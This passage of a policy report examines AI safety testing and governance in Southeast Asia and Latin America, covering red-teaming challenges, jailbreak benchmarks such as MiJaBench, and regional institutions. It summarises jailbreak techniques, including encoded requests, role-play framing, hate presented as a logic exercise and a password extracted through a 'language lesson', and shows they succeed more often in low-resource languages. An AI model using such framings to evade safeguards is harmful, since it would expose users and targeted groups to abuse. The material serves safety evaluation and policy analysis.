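GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that the applications were far more secure in English than in the regional languages. The table supports this for encoded requests, which succeeded more than twice as often in the regional languages. Attacks that hid the request in another task worked about equally well in both, and appeals to authority or politeness worked better in English. The regional averages also include Chinese, Hindi, Japanese and Korean. Because the same people attacked the same applications twice,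 a trick they learned in one language may have helped them in the other.

The most striking examples are weaker evidence than the averages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an early summary, describes a case involving only one participant and one application. The participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to break the application in English but got the code at once in Khmer. In another case, an application revealed its password in Khmer but not in English. However, the prompts differed in more than language, because the Khmer one was framed as a language lesson and the English one simply asked for hints.

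Vietnamese participants broke the easy applications within 30 minutes, then had much less success using Vietnamese prompts on applications set up for other languages, such as Malay. This small observation matters for how countries might divide the work, because a weakness in one language may not exist in another. Singapore therefore can't test on behalf of its neighbours without their speakers.

### MiJaBench and the other tests in Portuguese and Spanish

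The largest test involving a Latin American language comes from a university rather than a government. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) presents MiJaBench, a set of 43,961 jailbreak prompts, 25,981 in English and 17,980 in Portuguese. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil built it to find out which groups a model's safeguards protect. The prompts target 16 minority groups, 13 in English and 9 in Portuguese, with some covered in both languages.

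The researchers started from existing collections of hateful statements in each language rather than translating from English, because insults often don't carry over. A reference to watermelons, for example, can be a racist slur in American English but not in Portuguese. An AI model then combined each statement with an invented scenario and one of four jailbreak strategies, such as giving the tested model a role to play or presenting the hatred as a logic exercise. The team put every prompt to 14 models, and three AI judges voted on whether each answer was safe. On a sample of 2,112 answers graded by people, the vote matched the human grade 91.3% of the time in English and 89.6% in Portuguese.

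The measure is the defence rate, the share of attacks that a model refuses or otherwise handles safely. Within a single model, it differed by up to 42% depending only on which group the prompt attacked. Among the groups tested in both English and Portuguese, the rate was highest for attacks on Black people and lowest for attacks on people with disabilities. In English, these rates were 12.29 points above the average and 8.05 points below it. In Portuguese, the differences shrank to 4.91 points above and 4.07 below.

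MiJaBench shows that models treat groups of people unequally, though less so in Portuguese than in English. It doesn't show that models are less safe in Portuguese overall. Brito and colleagues suspect that models have picked up American debates about particular groups mainly from English text, and treat the groups more evenly in a language they handle less well. That explanation is plausible but untested. The English and Portuguese prompts also came from different collections, which could explain part of the difference. The benchmark has no harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

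Larger models had higher defence rates but also wider gaps between groups. In the Qwen 3 family, the overall rate rose from 2% in the smallest model to 16% in the largest, but attacks on people with disabilities still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Training can narrow the gap. After the researchers trained a small Llama model on examples of good refusals, its defence rate for Native Americans rose from 32% to 73%, even though the examples didn't include that group.

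The available evidence doesn't show whether newer models still have these gaps. Brito and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Singapore's 2026 challenge used models from 2025. Neither included any of the strongest models of late 2026. A Brazilian team could cheaply rerun MiJaBench on current models to check whether the gaps have closed.

Teams building Portuguese benchmarks don't always know about each other's work. *CLARIN-PT-LDB* (2026) states that, to its authors' knowledge, no Portuguese benchmark tested a model's safeguards, though MiJaBench had come out two months earlier. The team built one by machine-translating 939 English requests into European Portuguese and correcting the translations by hand.

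Spanish is in a worse position, since neither MiJaBench nor the second and third NAAIMES exercises included it. Tests from Spain would not fully substitute for Latin American ones. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) found that models know the culture of Spain better than that of Latin America. The study tested knowledge, not safety, but a model that misses a Peruvian or Honduran reference may also miss an insult that depends on it.

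### SEA-LION and Latam-GPT

Both regions have also built language models. AI Singapore, the national programme where Leslie Teo works, first released SEA-LION in 2023. Latam-GPT is a joint project of more than 60 institutions. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, leads the project and is its main funder along with a regional development bank. Latam-GPT was launched in February 2026 (Dawn, *Chile launches Latam-GPT*), and the downloadable model is dated 29 May (Featherless, *Llama 3.1 70B LatamGPT SFT 1.0*, 2026).

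SEA-LION has had more published safety testing. Besides the two Singapore challenges, it was tested on SEA-SafeguardBench, which researchers from AI Singapore helped to build. The benchmark has 21,640 samples in English and seven regional languages: Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. It tests whether a model can recognise harmful text, which is a different skill from refusing to write it.

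Across 20 models, scores for recognizing harmful prompts were between 5 and 6 points lower out of 100 in the regional languages than in English. SEA-LION scored within 1.5 points of the Gemma model it was built on in every part of the test in those languages, so its regional training seems to have added little on this measure. Culture was a bigger obstacle than language. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9 to 65.2, even in English, when the prompts asked for content that broke local taboos. Some of that drop may come from the contested "sensitive" cases, which the researchers had to count as either safe or harmful.

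A harmful-content filter trained for Southeast Asia can work almost as well in the region's languages as in English. The largest filter described in *SEA-Guard* (2026) scored 79.9 in English and between 78.0 and 80.6 in the seven regional languages, whereas Google's commercial filter, Model Armor, scored 47.8 in English and 29.2 in Burmese. But the regional filter wrongly flagged about 27% of harmless answers, compared with about 10% for Google's.

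Public evidence of safety testing on Latam-GPT is hard to find. At the launch, Access Partnership's *Launch of the first open large language model for Latin America* listed safety testing among the next steps. A copy of LatamGPT's model card warns against using the model in health, education, finance, justice or public safety without additional controls, but this warning doesn't show that the model was tested. Meta's own safety test results can't substitute for tests of Latam-GPT. In *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, vgaraujov explains that Latam-GPT and Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 share a base model, so Latam-GPT was not built from the version that Meta had trained to chat safely.

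Its performance has had more attention. In *Local Knowledge at a Price*, vgaraujov found it weaker than Llama 3.1 on all but one of the general tests, but stronger on knowledge of Latin America. A similar project has shown that publishing safety results is feasible. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), on a model for European Portuguese, includes the success rates of attacks and reports that a final round of training cut them by more than half. An automated judge graded the results, so those figures need the same human check as any others.

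### Systems already in use

All the tests so far involved general-purpose models or simulated applications, so they are open to the objection from Galdon Clavell and Magaard that AI safety institutes don't examine systems already in use.

Their best examples are from Latin America. Between 2019 and 2020, their organisation, Eticas, audited a national system that used 280 variables to score 3.9 million children for welfare risk. They found that it worked in practice as a poverty detector and often scored children whose data it had never seen in training. The audit report remains unpublished. In Buenos Aires, technical examinations ordered by a court in 2022 showed that operators of a facial recognition system for finding fugitives had run searches on more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list.

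Testing with Spanish prompts would not have uncovered either problem, because the child-welfare system is not conversational and the fault in Buenos Aires lay in how people used the system there. Finding such faults requires access to records and the legal power to demand them, and the NAAIMES exercises provide neither.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the institutes as limited to frontier risks such as biological and cyber misuse, loss of control and election interference. That claim is too broad. The joint exercises tested for fraud and breaches of privacy, which already affect ordinary people, and the language exercise used two modest models that anyone could download.

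Singapore has also tested applications in real use, through a body separate from its safety institute. In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary launched a pilot that paired organisations already using generative AI with specialist testing firms. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks and mostly wrote tests for each application.

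A related scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, included a chatbot from the technology arm of Thailand's Kasikornbank that explained insurance and other benefits to staff. GovInsider reports that testers questioned it in Thai, romanised Thai, English and a mixture of Thai and English. When asked in Thai about the stock exchange, the chatbot named particular shares in a way that could be taken as investment advice. The test assessed a real company's system in a Southeast Asian language, though it may not count as a fully published audit.

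The bank's chatbot is also a much easier case than a welfare agency's scoring system. The bank volunteered, and the testers looked at what the chatbot wrote, not how its answers affected people. The criticism holds for public systems that score or identify people, and a government can't expect a NAAIMES-style institute to examine them unless it gives the institute that job.

Latin American universities already have some of the experience needed for this testing. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires worked backwards from the published method of a system for predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta, Argentina, and found that its training data were contaminated. In Chile, the GobLab at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez has worked with public agencies since 2021 to assess more than a dozen of their models for bias and transparency, but it has published case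 summaries rather than full audits.

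## Southeast Asian institutions and the ASEAN AI Safety Network

A government that wants AI systems tested regularly, whether frontier models or a welfare agency's software, needs an organisation responsible for testing them. In Southeast Asia, only Singapore clearly has one. Malaysia is building one, and Vietnam has passed a broad AI law. The ASEAN governments have also agreed to create a regional body, the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI Safe), but thirteen months later there is little public sign that it has started work.

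### National institutes and laws

Singapore's AI Safety Institute is part of Nanyang Technological University. In May 2024 the government gave the role to the university's Digital Trust Centre, which already researched privacy and other ways of making digital systems trustworthy. The institute studies how to test AI models and how to build and deploy them safely, and has no regulatory powers. Its best-known work is joint testing with other members of NAAIMES.

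Other Singaporean agencies do much of the practical work. IMDA organises the red-teaming challenges and pairs companies with testing firms. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which licenses banks, deals with AI that already affects customers. *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026) describes how MAS reviewed AI at selected banks in 2024 and then published good practices. Under these practices, banks should know what their AI systems do, test them before and after they go live, and ask suppliers to report any change to a model. MAS can't fine a bank for ignoring this advice, but it can check for compliance during inspections and scrutinise the bank more closely. This gives MAS more influence over systems in use than the safety institute has, without requiring an AI law.

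Malaysia's institute is at a much earlier stage. On 24 November 2026, Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo told parliament that the government was developing a Malaysia AI Safety Institute under a body called AI Malaysia. According to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026), the institute will research, test and assess safety risks, and develop evaluation methods and safety standards. The short report gives no opening date, budget or staff numbers. Gobind also spoke about children who become emotionally dependent on chatbots, so "AI safety" here covers much more than frontier models.

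The Malaysian government is also preparing an AI Governance Bill, which Gobind expects to introduce early in 2027, Kashyap reports. The bill would set up a system for reporting AI incidents, so that officials could look for patterns and adjust safeguards. If the bill and the planned institute both go ahead, the institute could use those reports to decide what to test. An institute would also give Malaysia the usual qualification for joining NAAIMES.

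Vietnam's AI law, the first comprehensive one in Southeast Asia, took effect on 1 March 2026. Like the EU's, it sorts systems by the harm they could do and sets stricter requirements for the riskier ones, including documentation, testing, monitoring and human oversight. Foreign providers of high-risk systems must keep a contact point in Vietnam. If a system needs certification before use, the foreign provider must also have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there.

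Many of these duties don't apply in practice yet. Systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Two days before the law took effect, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month moratorium. Kashyap warns that the rules may be hard to enforce against a foreign company that ignores them, but points out that the regulator can still hold a Vietnamese bank or hospital responsible for checking the model it chose.

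Vietnam's binding rules only work if somebody in the country can judge whether a test was any good. Vietnam has no place in NAAIMES or on the scientific panels, so it has little contact with the groups that develop test methods. Singapore plays a strong part in developing these methods but prefers guidance to legislation.

Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand have AI policies and research centres, but apparently no government-backed institute for testing advanced models. In September 2026, two Indonesian presidential regulations, on an AI roadmap and on AI ethics, were awaiting signature. Indonesia's banking regulator has already issued guidance on AI governance, so it could follow the MAS example before the regulations are signed. The Philippine trade department launched a Center for AI Research in 2024, and Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency has a centre that advises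 organisations on AI governance. Such bodies could supply an institute's first staff, as existing agencies did in Germany.

There is no sign of a comparable institute in Vietnam, Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar or Timor-Leste. Superamanian (2026), an ASEAN Secretariat official, reports in the presentation *ASEAN’s AI Strategy and guidance for Member Countries* that all eleven ASEAN members have a strategy or roadmap for AI or the digital economy. But writing a strategy costs far less than employing a team of testers, and Superamanian notes that the members' levels of "AI maturity" vary.

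### ASEAN's guides, roadmap and working group

ASEAN had already agreed on three sets of AI guidance before its leaders decided to create the network. All three are voluntary. They differ mainly in the kind of AI they cover and the people they address:

| Text | Agreed | Main readers | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | February 2024 | Organisations that build or use "traditional" AI | Seven principles and practical advice, plus eight recommendations to policymakers |
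| Expanded Guide, on generative AI | January 2025 | Policymakers | Risks of systems that generate text, images and other content, with policy recommendations |
| Responsible AI Roadmap | January 2025 | Lawmakers, policymakers and regulators | Steps for governments to take by 2030 |
| Declaration on ASEAN AI Safe | October 2025 | ASEAN governments and officials | Agreement to create a standing body for cooperation |

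IMDA led the writing of the first guide, and the region's digital ministers launched it in Singapore. ASEAN (2024) presents it as a practical guide for organisations using AI commercially and excludes military uses. It helps companies decide how closely people should be involved in decisions made with AI, and also covers internal oversight, day-to-day operations and communication with customers. The United States, China and the EU commented on the text, as did companies.

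The Expanded Guide comes closest to AI safety in the narrow sense. According to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, it addresses six risks of generative AI and explores "frontier and systemic risks" from highly advanced models. The roadmap turns principles into steps for governments. One of its aims is a "regionally concerted approach" to responsible AI (ASEAN, 2025).

In March 2024, officials meeting in Phnom Penh set up the Working Group on AI Governance, as the first guide had recommended. The digital ministers expanded its mandate in January 2025 to leading and coordinating ASEAN's main AI initiatives. The group, chaired by IMDA, covers safety, standards and regulation, and its tasks include sharing information, conducting joint research and holding workshops.

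The group held its fourth and fifth meetings in Singapore in June and September 2025. Officials combined the June meeting with a Microsoft seminar on the AI economy and the September one with a training programme run with Google and a Singaporean university's school of public policy. Such partnerships let the group do more on a small budget, but they also mean officials learn about AI partly from companies they may later have to regulate.

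Formally, the working group already had most of the tasks that ASEAN's leaders later gave to ASEAN AI Safe. The main thing the network would add seems to be a permanent secretariat.

### What the declaration provides for

ASEAN leaders adopted the declaration in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). The network is voluntary and non-binding and respects national sovereignty, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. Digital Policy Alert's *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* lists ten participating governments but not Timor-Leste, which ASEAN says became a member on 26 October. Timor-Leste may be missing only because it had just joined.

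CADE lists the network's functions as sharing knowledge, coordinating research, encouraging cooperation between disciplines and supporting national and regional safeguards. The risks it mentions include misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and the members' uneven technical capacity. This is a broad use of "AI safety", and frontier models are at most one part of it. CADE's summary includes no duty to test models or arrangement for access to unreleased ones.

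ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, has described the purpose of ASEAN AI Safe more ambitiously, telling audiences there is a shared consensus that "AI must not surpass or replace humans". But none of its listed functions deals specifically with loss of control. The network looks more like a training and coordination body than an AI safety institute, although members could use its research function for joint tests.

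The network would fit into an existing chain of officials. The declaration leaves the digital ministers, who meet once a year, to define how the network operates. Below them is the ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting, which the working group advises, and the network is to support both with expertise. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) adds that a Governing Council of senior officials would set the network's direction and a secretariat would run it. Governments would keep close control under this plan. It is less clear how the network and the working group would divide the work, since both would share information, promote research and deal with outside partners.

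Malaysia has led most of the work on the network. It made the network one of the economic priorities of its year as ASEAN chair, carried out the feasibility study, consulted the other members and was responsible for writing the formal proposal. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025), a release from the government agency that hosted the study, foresees a permanent secretariat in Malaysia. If Malaysia's national institute also opens, the secretariat could call on testers in the same country. For now, the network depends heavily on a single government's interest.

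The declaration names as partners ASEAN's other specialised bodies, the foreign governments known as dialogue partners, companies, universities and civil society. CADE, which works with civil society groups, concludes that the declaration makes civil society "an integral component" of the design. That seems generous, because being named as a partner doesn't entitle an organisation to an invitation, and the planned Governing Council consists of officials.

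China, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States all presented plans for digital cooperation with ASEAN in 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting 2026* (2026). China's plan included open-source models, and AI was one of six priorities in the American plan. If the ASEAN AI Safety Network worked with both countries, it would have to manage their rivalry.

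The leaders deferred the decision on funding and asked the digital ministers to work out a sustainable model. ASEAN has an information technology fund, which supports a dialogue on AI between governments and companies, but there is no public sign that members have set any of it aside for the network.

ASEAN also has some compute that the network might use. In the chair's statement from its May 2026 summit, ASEAN (2026) welcomed its first shared high-performance computing facility, which is open to every member and delivers 4.2 petaflops of GPU computing power. The statement doesn't give the numerical precision behind that figure, so the facility could be equivalent to anything from about four to about sixty of Nvidia's H100 chips. Even four would be enough to test many downloadable models, though researchers in health and other sciences will want to use the facility too.

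### The slipping launch date

The digital ministers endorsed the project in Bangkok in January 2025, before the feasibility study. Kao announced the project at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July (Anuar 2025, *ASEAN To Establish AI Safety Initiative*). Two weeks later, Kao looked forward to the network's formal establishment "by early 2026" (Kao 2025, *Special Address at the ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*).

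After the leaders adopted the declaration in October, the next step was a formal proposal from Malaysia detailing how the network would be organised and run. The US-ASEAN Business Council expected the digital ministers to consider the proposal in Hanoi in January 2026 and the headquarters to open soon after they approved it. The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reports that the ministers endorsed the declaration, which the leaders had already adopted, and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. Neither The Star nor Crowell & Moring mentions approval of the detailed proposal, the document that mattered for staffing and funding.

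The promised date then became vaguer. Superamanian's slides from March gave only the year, 2026. In May, the economic section of the chair's statement welcomed a proposed AI hub for small firms and an AI summit planned for September, but didn't mention ASEAN AI Safe, although Malaysia had promoted the network as an economic project. In *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* on 18 July, Kao (2026) repeated much of the previous August's speech but now promised that the network would be "formally established within this year".

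ASEAN's November meetings in Manila were the obvious occasion to keep that promise. Silvestre (2026) reports in *Asean signs digital economy pact as PH pushes responsible AI adoption* that ministers from all eleven members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement on 14 November. No decision on ASEAN AI Safe seems to have become public, and by early December there was no public record of a budget, a director or other staff.

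EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026) and Sputnik Việt Nam's *ASEAN* (2026) both report that the Manila summit produced a new partnership between ASEAN and Japan on AI safety and security. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi presented it as a response to new dangers from the rapid development of AI. Japan could be a useful partner because it has its own institute and experience of the NAAIMES tests. However, Sputnik Việt Nam's account includes no funding, programme of work or link to ASEAN AI Safe.

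The delay does not yet seem extraordinary compared with the progress of ASEAN's regional computer emergency response team, which was launched in Singapore in October 2024. According to Crowell & Moring, the team was fully operational by January 2026 and had brought every member onto its information-sharing platform. ASEAN's leaders were more cautious in May, welcoming only "progress in operationalising" it. Even by Crowell & Moring's account, the team took up to 15 months to become fully operational after its formal launch, and ASEAN AI Safe has not had a formal launch. The digital ministers will next meet in Brunei in January 2027, a year after they were due to approve the plan.

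### Consensus and voluntary commitments

Under the ASEAN Charter, in force since 2008, members make decisions by consultation and consensus. They don't normally vote, so a firm objection from one government is usually enough to stop a proposal. If officials and ministers can't agree, the leaders can decide how to settle the matter. The Charter lets some members move ahead of others on economic commitments, but only if every member agrees. Members also promise not to interfere in each other's internal affairs.

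These rules would limit ASEAN AI Safe even if it had plenty of money. It could invite members to share test results but couldn't require them to. If the Governing Council followed ASEAN's usual practice, a report criticising one member's use of facial recognition would need the agreement of that member's own official. Members would also find it difficult to agree on a shared standard for harmful content. The annotators on SEA-SafeguardBench disagreed about politically sensitive texts, and governments would find agreement harder.

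Consensus also affects funding. The ASEAN Charter requires members to pay equal shares of the Secretariat's operating budget, although Singapore's economy is many times larger than that of Laos or Timor-Leste. If ASEAN AI Safe used the same rule, its budget would be limited by what the poorest members could afford. Malaysia or a foreign donor could pay more, but would probably gain more influence over what the network does.

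National laws are diverging. In 2024 most members preferred voluntary rules for all sectors, according to an ASEAN business bulletin (2024). Now Vietnam has a binding law, Malaysia is drafting one and Singapore still relies largely on guidance. *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, a policy brief from ERIA, a research institute that advises ASEAN, lists fragmented policies among the barriers to inclusive growth. A standard that suited all eleven governments would probably have to be quite general. Agreeing on how to run and report a test might be easier, because a regulator in Hanoi and a bank in Singapore could both use the results under their own rules.

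ASEAN can also make binding agreements when its members want them enough. The Digital Economy Framework Agreement that they signed in Manila is legally binding and covers online trade, digital payments, data flows and cybersecurity. In August 2025 Kao called its conclusion a priority for that year, but members did not sign it until fifteen months later. The agreement also covers AI, but Superamanian describes the aim there as regulatory cooperation on emerging technologies, so it seems unlikely to give ASEAN AI Safe any power to examine a model.

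Supporters of the network see its voluntary form as an advantage. MyDIGITAL argues that a collaborative approach that recognises members' different stages lets all of them take part and benefit. If the network had copied the usual entry condition of NAAIMES, it would have started with Singapore alone. Because ASEAN AI Safe requires neither an institute nor a new law, officials from Laos or Timor-Leste could learn how testing works before their governments decided whether to fund it. Binding duties might also have kept some governments out or delayed the declaration for years.

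This is a good argument for open membership, but it doesn't show that the network will achieve much. IMDA brought people from almost every ASEAN member into its 2026 red-teaming challenge without a regional secretariat, so one willing government can evidently run an exercise that includes its less well-equipped neighbours. The network would add something if it kept participants in contact between exercises, stored their prompts and results in one place and helped them repeat the tests on newer models in their own countries. Voluntary rules allow all of this, but it requires permanent staff, so the network's lack of a budget is a bigger problem than its lack of legal force.

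### Singapore as chair in 2027

The ASEAN chair changes every year, and each chair has its own priorities, so a project that one chair starts may lose attention before it is running. Malaysia promoted the safety network in 2025. In 2026 the Philippines focused on helping small businesses use AI and planned a leaders' declaration on that subject for the November summit.

Singapore takes over the ASEAN chair from the Philippines in 2027 and intends to continue its work. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) reports a speech that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, gave in Jakarta in June. She promised to bring together small firms, workers and governments to use AI better, and to invest more in shared language models, governance toolkits and training programmes for the region. Singapore also wants to ease the movement of data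 across borders and align members' approaches to AI governance.

Josephine Teo argued that most countries can't realistically own every layer of AI, from chips to applications, and should focus on being able to govern it and choose their own partners. That is also an argument for sharing the cost of testing. Baharudin's report of the speech doesn't mention ASEAN AI Safe, but the minister was speaking at an economic conference, so the omission is weak evidence of Singapore's intentions. The governance toolkits could include testing tools, and one of the network's purposes is to align members' approaches.

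Singapore, however, could carry out all of these plans without the network. It has its own institute and IMDA chairs the working group, so it could provide the toolkits and training itself while the secretariat in Kuala Lumpur waited for money. It could also lend the secretariat some experienced testers, giving the network technical staff before the members had agreed on a permanent budget.

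## Latin American laws, ministerial summits and the missing safety institute

No Latin American government runs an AI safety institute, so no country in the region can lend its neighbours experienced testers as Singapore could. But the region has cooperated on AI for longer than ASEAN AI Safe has. Ministers from Latin America and the Caribbean first met to discuss AI in October 2023, about a week before the Bletchley Park summit. They have since agreed on two roadmaps, and several national parliaments are considering bills that borrow heavily from EU law. Most of this work is about the ethics and use of AI, and none of it has produced a government body that tests advanced models.

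### Five ministerial meetings

| Meeting | Countries | Main commitments | Follow-up | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago, October 2023 | Signatories not listed | Prepare a regional AI council; study the need for new laws | Working group led by Chile | "Safety and security" as one of many principles |
| Cartagena, August 2024 | 17, of which 14 Latin American | Seek common positions in international forums | Left to the Montevideo meeting | "Safe" AI as a general aim |
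| Montevideo, October 2024 | 20 present | Roadmap with 11 products | Checks every six months; yearly summits | One passing mention in the declaration |
| Santo Domingo, June 2026 | More than 20 | Second roadmap; group of disinformation specialists | Permanent working group; yearly summits | Disinformation, but apparently no testing of models |
| Madrid, November 2026 | 20, including European states | AI alliance; 13 priorities | Voluntary contributions | "Safe, ethical and responsible" AI as the aim |

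In the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), ministers complained that developing countries had been absent or poorly represented in the global governance of technology, and they wanted the region to be more than a supplier of raw data and cheap manual annotation. The same complaint came up later about Kenya's part in the second NAAIMES exercise. The ministers' remedy was a working group, led by Chile, to prepare an intergovernmental AI council for Latin America and the Caribbean. Each country promised to name a contact person, and Chile was to call a meeting in the first half of 2024.

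Colombia hosted a separate meeting in Cartagena the following August. The *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024), unlike the Santiago and Montevideo texts, lists its participants: 14 Latin American states plus Guyana, Suriname and Curaçao (a self-governing part of the Kingdom of the Netherlands). Bolivia, El Salvador, Mexico, Nicaragua and Venezuela were not among them.

The Cartagena text deals most directly with the region's representation in international bodies. The participants agreed to work towards coordinated positions in AI forums and wanted countries from the region to help design any international framework for governing AI. They also promised to exchange good practice on building, though not testing, general-purpose and advanced models in Spanish and Portuguese. There is no public sign that they have since agreed on a common approach to NAAIMES.

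Two months later, ministers and senior officials met in Uruguay. Twenty countries attended, according to Dominican Today's *Dominican Republic to host third AI Ethics Ministerial Summit* (2024). In the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), they stressed each country's power to set its own policies, transferred leadership of the working group from Chile to Uruguay and approved a roadmap.

The roadmap, the *Hoja de Ruta de Inteligencia Artificial Ética* (2024), was more concrete than anything before it. It lists 11 products, nearly all due within 12 months. They include a method for designing AI regulation and supervising compliance, workshops for political leaders, and a study of how much high-performance computing the region needs and how countries might share it. Another study was to examine racism and discrimination in AI systems for public security, a sensible choice given that Buenos Aires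 police had misused facial recognition.

UNESCO and CAF, the region's development bank, agreed to provide technical and financial support, so the working group had a secretariat from the start. The lack of one has held up ASEAN AI Safe. The support may also have shaped the agenda. The process is based on UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and uses UNESCO's methods for assessing countries and systems, which helps explain why ministers speak of ethics much more than safety.

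The ministers had agreed to meet every year, and Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025) gave the dates of the next summit as 2 and 3 October 2025. They met almost nine months late, on 25 and 26 June 2026.

*Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), an OECD summary of the outcome, reports that ministers made the working group a permanent coordinating body and established yearly summits. These decisions, two of the main ones in Santo Domingo, partly repeated the Montevideo text, which had already called the group a space for "permanent dialogue" and the summit an annual meeting. The wording on the group is now stronger, because its duties include monitoring and updating the roadmap and coordinating with other regional and international networks. The Dominican Republic chairs the group for 2026 and 2027, according to DiarioDigitalRD's *República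 Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

The 2024 roadmap had also already planned a subgroup of national institutions to exchange practices and develop joint measures against disinformation, particularly around elections. The new disinformation group is to include technical specialists, academics and people from international organisations, according to SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026). They are to monitor disinformation, gather evidence and develop practical tools, including a playbook for responding quickly to incidents.

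The plan for an intergovernmental council, the original reason for the working group, seems to have been dropped. Neither the Montevideo declaration nor the OECD's summary of the Santo Domingo declaration mentions it. A permanent working group may be the more realistic version of the same idea, but it consists of officials and has no power over the governments that send them.

There is also no public tally of how many of the first 11 products the governments finished. Ministers in Santo Domingo credited the first roadmap with progress on regional instruments and described the second, which also covers 12 months, as a move from planning to implementation. Gisselle Burbano, who leads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in the region, told SciDev.Net that the most important indicator was "not how many documents are produced" but how many countries turned the commitments into policy. It is too early to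 judge the second roadmap by that measure.

### The Madrid alliance

The most recent text comes from the wider Ibero-American community, which consists of the 19 Latin American states, Spain, Portugal and Andorra. Its digital ministers met in Madrid on 3 November 2026. El Día's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026) reports that they approved a declaration with 13 priorities and launched an AI alliance. Its aims include safe and responsible AI, secure data exchange, and what the ministers called digital, cultural and linguistic sovereignty.

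In June, Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning in Uruguay, welcomed the Santo Domingo agreement but criticized it in comments to SciDev.Net for omitting the word "sovereignty". The Montevideo declaration had used the word, and its return in Madrid suggests that governments want their own models and data at least as much as they want to check other people's.

Twenty of the 22 countries joined the alliance, but Argentina and Paraguay did not, according to ABC Color's *Iberoamérica crea una alianza para impulsar una inteligencia artificial propia* (2026). The ministers then sent the text to their leaders for adoption, as Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026) reports. At the leaders' summit, Argentina's President Javier Milei dissociated the country from the agreements on AI (Europa Press' *Líderes iberoamericanos rechazan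 la "coerción" en la región* (2026)). Yet Argentina and Paraguay had both signed the Cartagena declaration in 2024, when Milei was already president. Signing one of these texts therefore does not reliably predict whether the same government will join the next project.

The alliance's funding is probably modest. Members may make voluntary contributions of up to €500,000 a year. If that limit applies to each country and all twenty gave the maximum, the total would be €10 million a year, roughly the annual budget of a typical AI safety institute in 2024. If it applies to the alliance as a whole, the money would pay for a few staff and some events. It is not yet clear whether any of the 13 priorities involves testing models.

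### Whether the roadmaps leave out AI safety

Levy Daniel (2025), in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, praised the 2024 roadmap as practical but found that it didn't address AI safety. The products that governments agreed to deliver are a better test of this than a word search, because the Spanish *seguridad* means both safety and security, and ministers routinely attach *segura* to AI, along with "ethical" and "responsible".

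By that test, the finding holds for AI safety in the narrow sense, because none of the 11 products is about evaluating models, red-teaming, frontier risks or loss of control. The roadmap mentions generative AI and large language models, but its specific plans for them concern energy use, computing and data.

The finding is too strong if AI safety includes misuse and failures of ordinary systems. Levy Daniel uses the term roughly this broadly, with examples such as misleading answers in Spanish and training on Latin Americans' personal data. The 2024 roadmap covered AI-generated disinformation, a form of misuse. It also included plans for yearly reports on the use of UNESCO's ethical impact assessment method, which assesses a system's possible effects on people before an organisation uses it.

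The 2026 roadmap changes less than one might expect from its new institutions. The OECD's summary lists its outputs as the disinformation group and its playbook, an online course on gender and AI, a regional standard for data infrastructure, and studies and workshops on infrastructure and on controlled spaces for experimenting with data. The summary mentions neither AI safety nor model testing, so the narrow version of Levy Daniel's finding still appears to be right 16 months later.

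The disinformation group could still become useful for safety testing. A group that collects examples of AI-generated falsehoods in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages could help test whether models refuse to produce them. But Luciana Benotti, who studies language models at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, told SciDev.Net that there is no mathematical way to separate true from false output in generative models. Testers could measure how readily a model helps with a disinformation campaign, but they couldn't certify that its answers are true.

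Levy Daniel also wanted the regional meetings to take part in international discussions on AI safety, including those of the institutes that now form NAAIMES. The working group's new duty to coordinate with international networks gives it a reason to ask to join them. However, NAAIMES members send technical experts, while the working group consists of officials whose agenda is mostly ethics and public policy. It could pass on the region's concerns, but it would have to find testers before it could contribute results.

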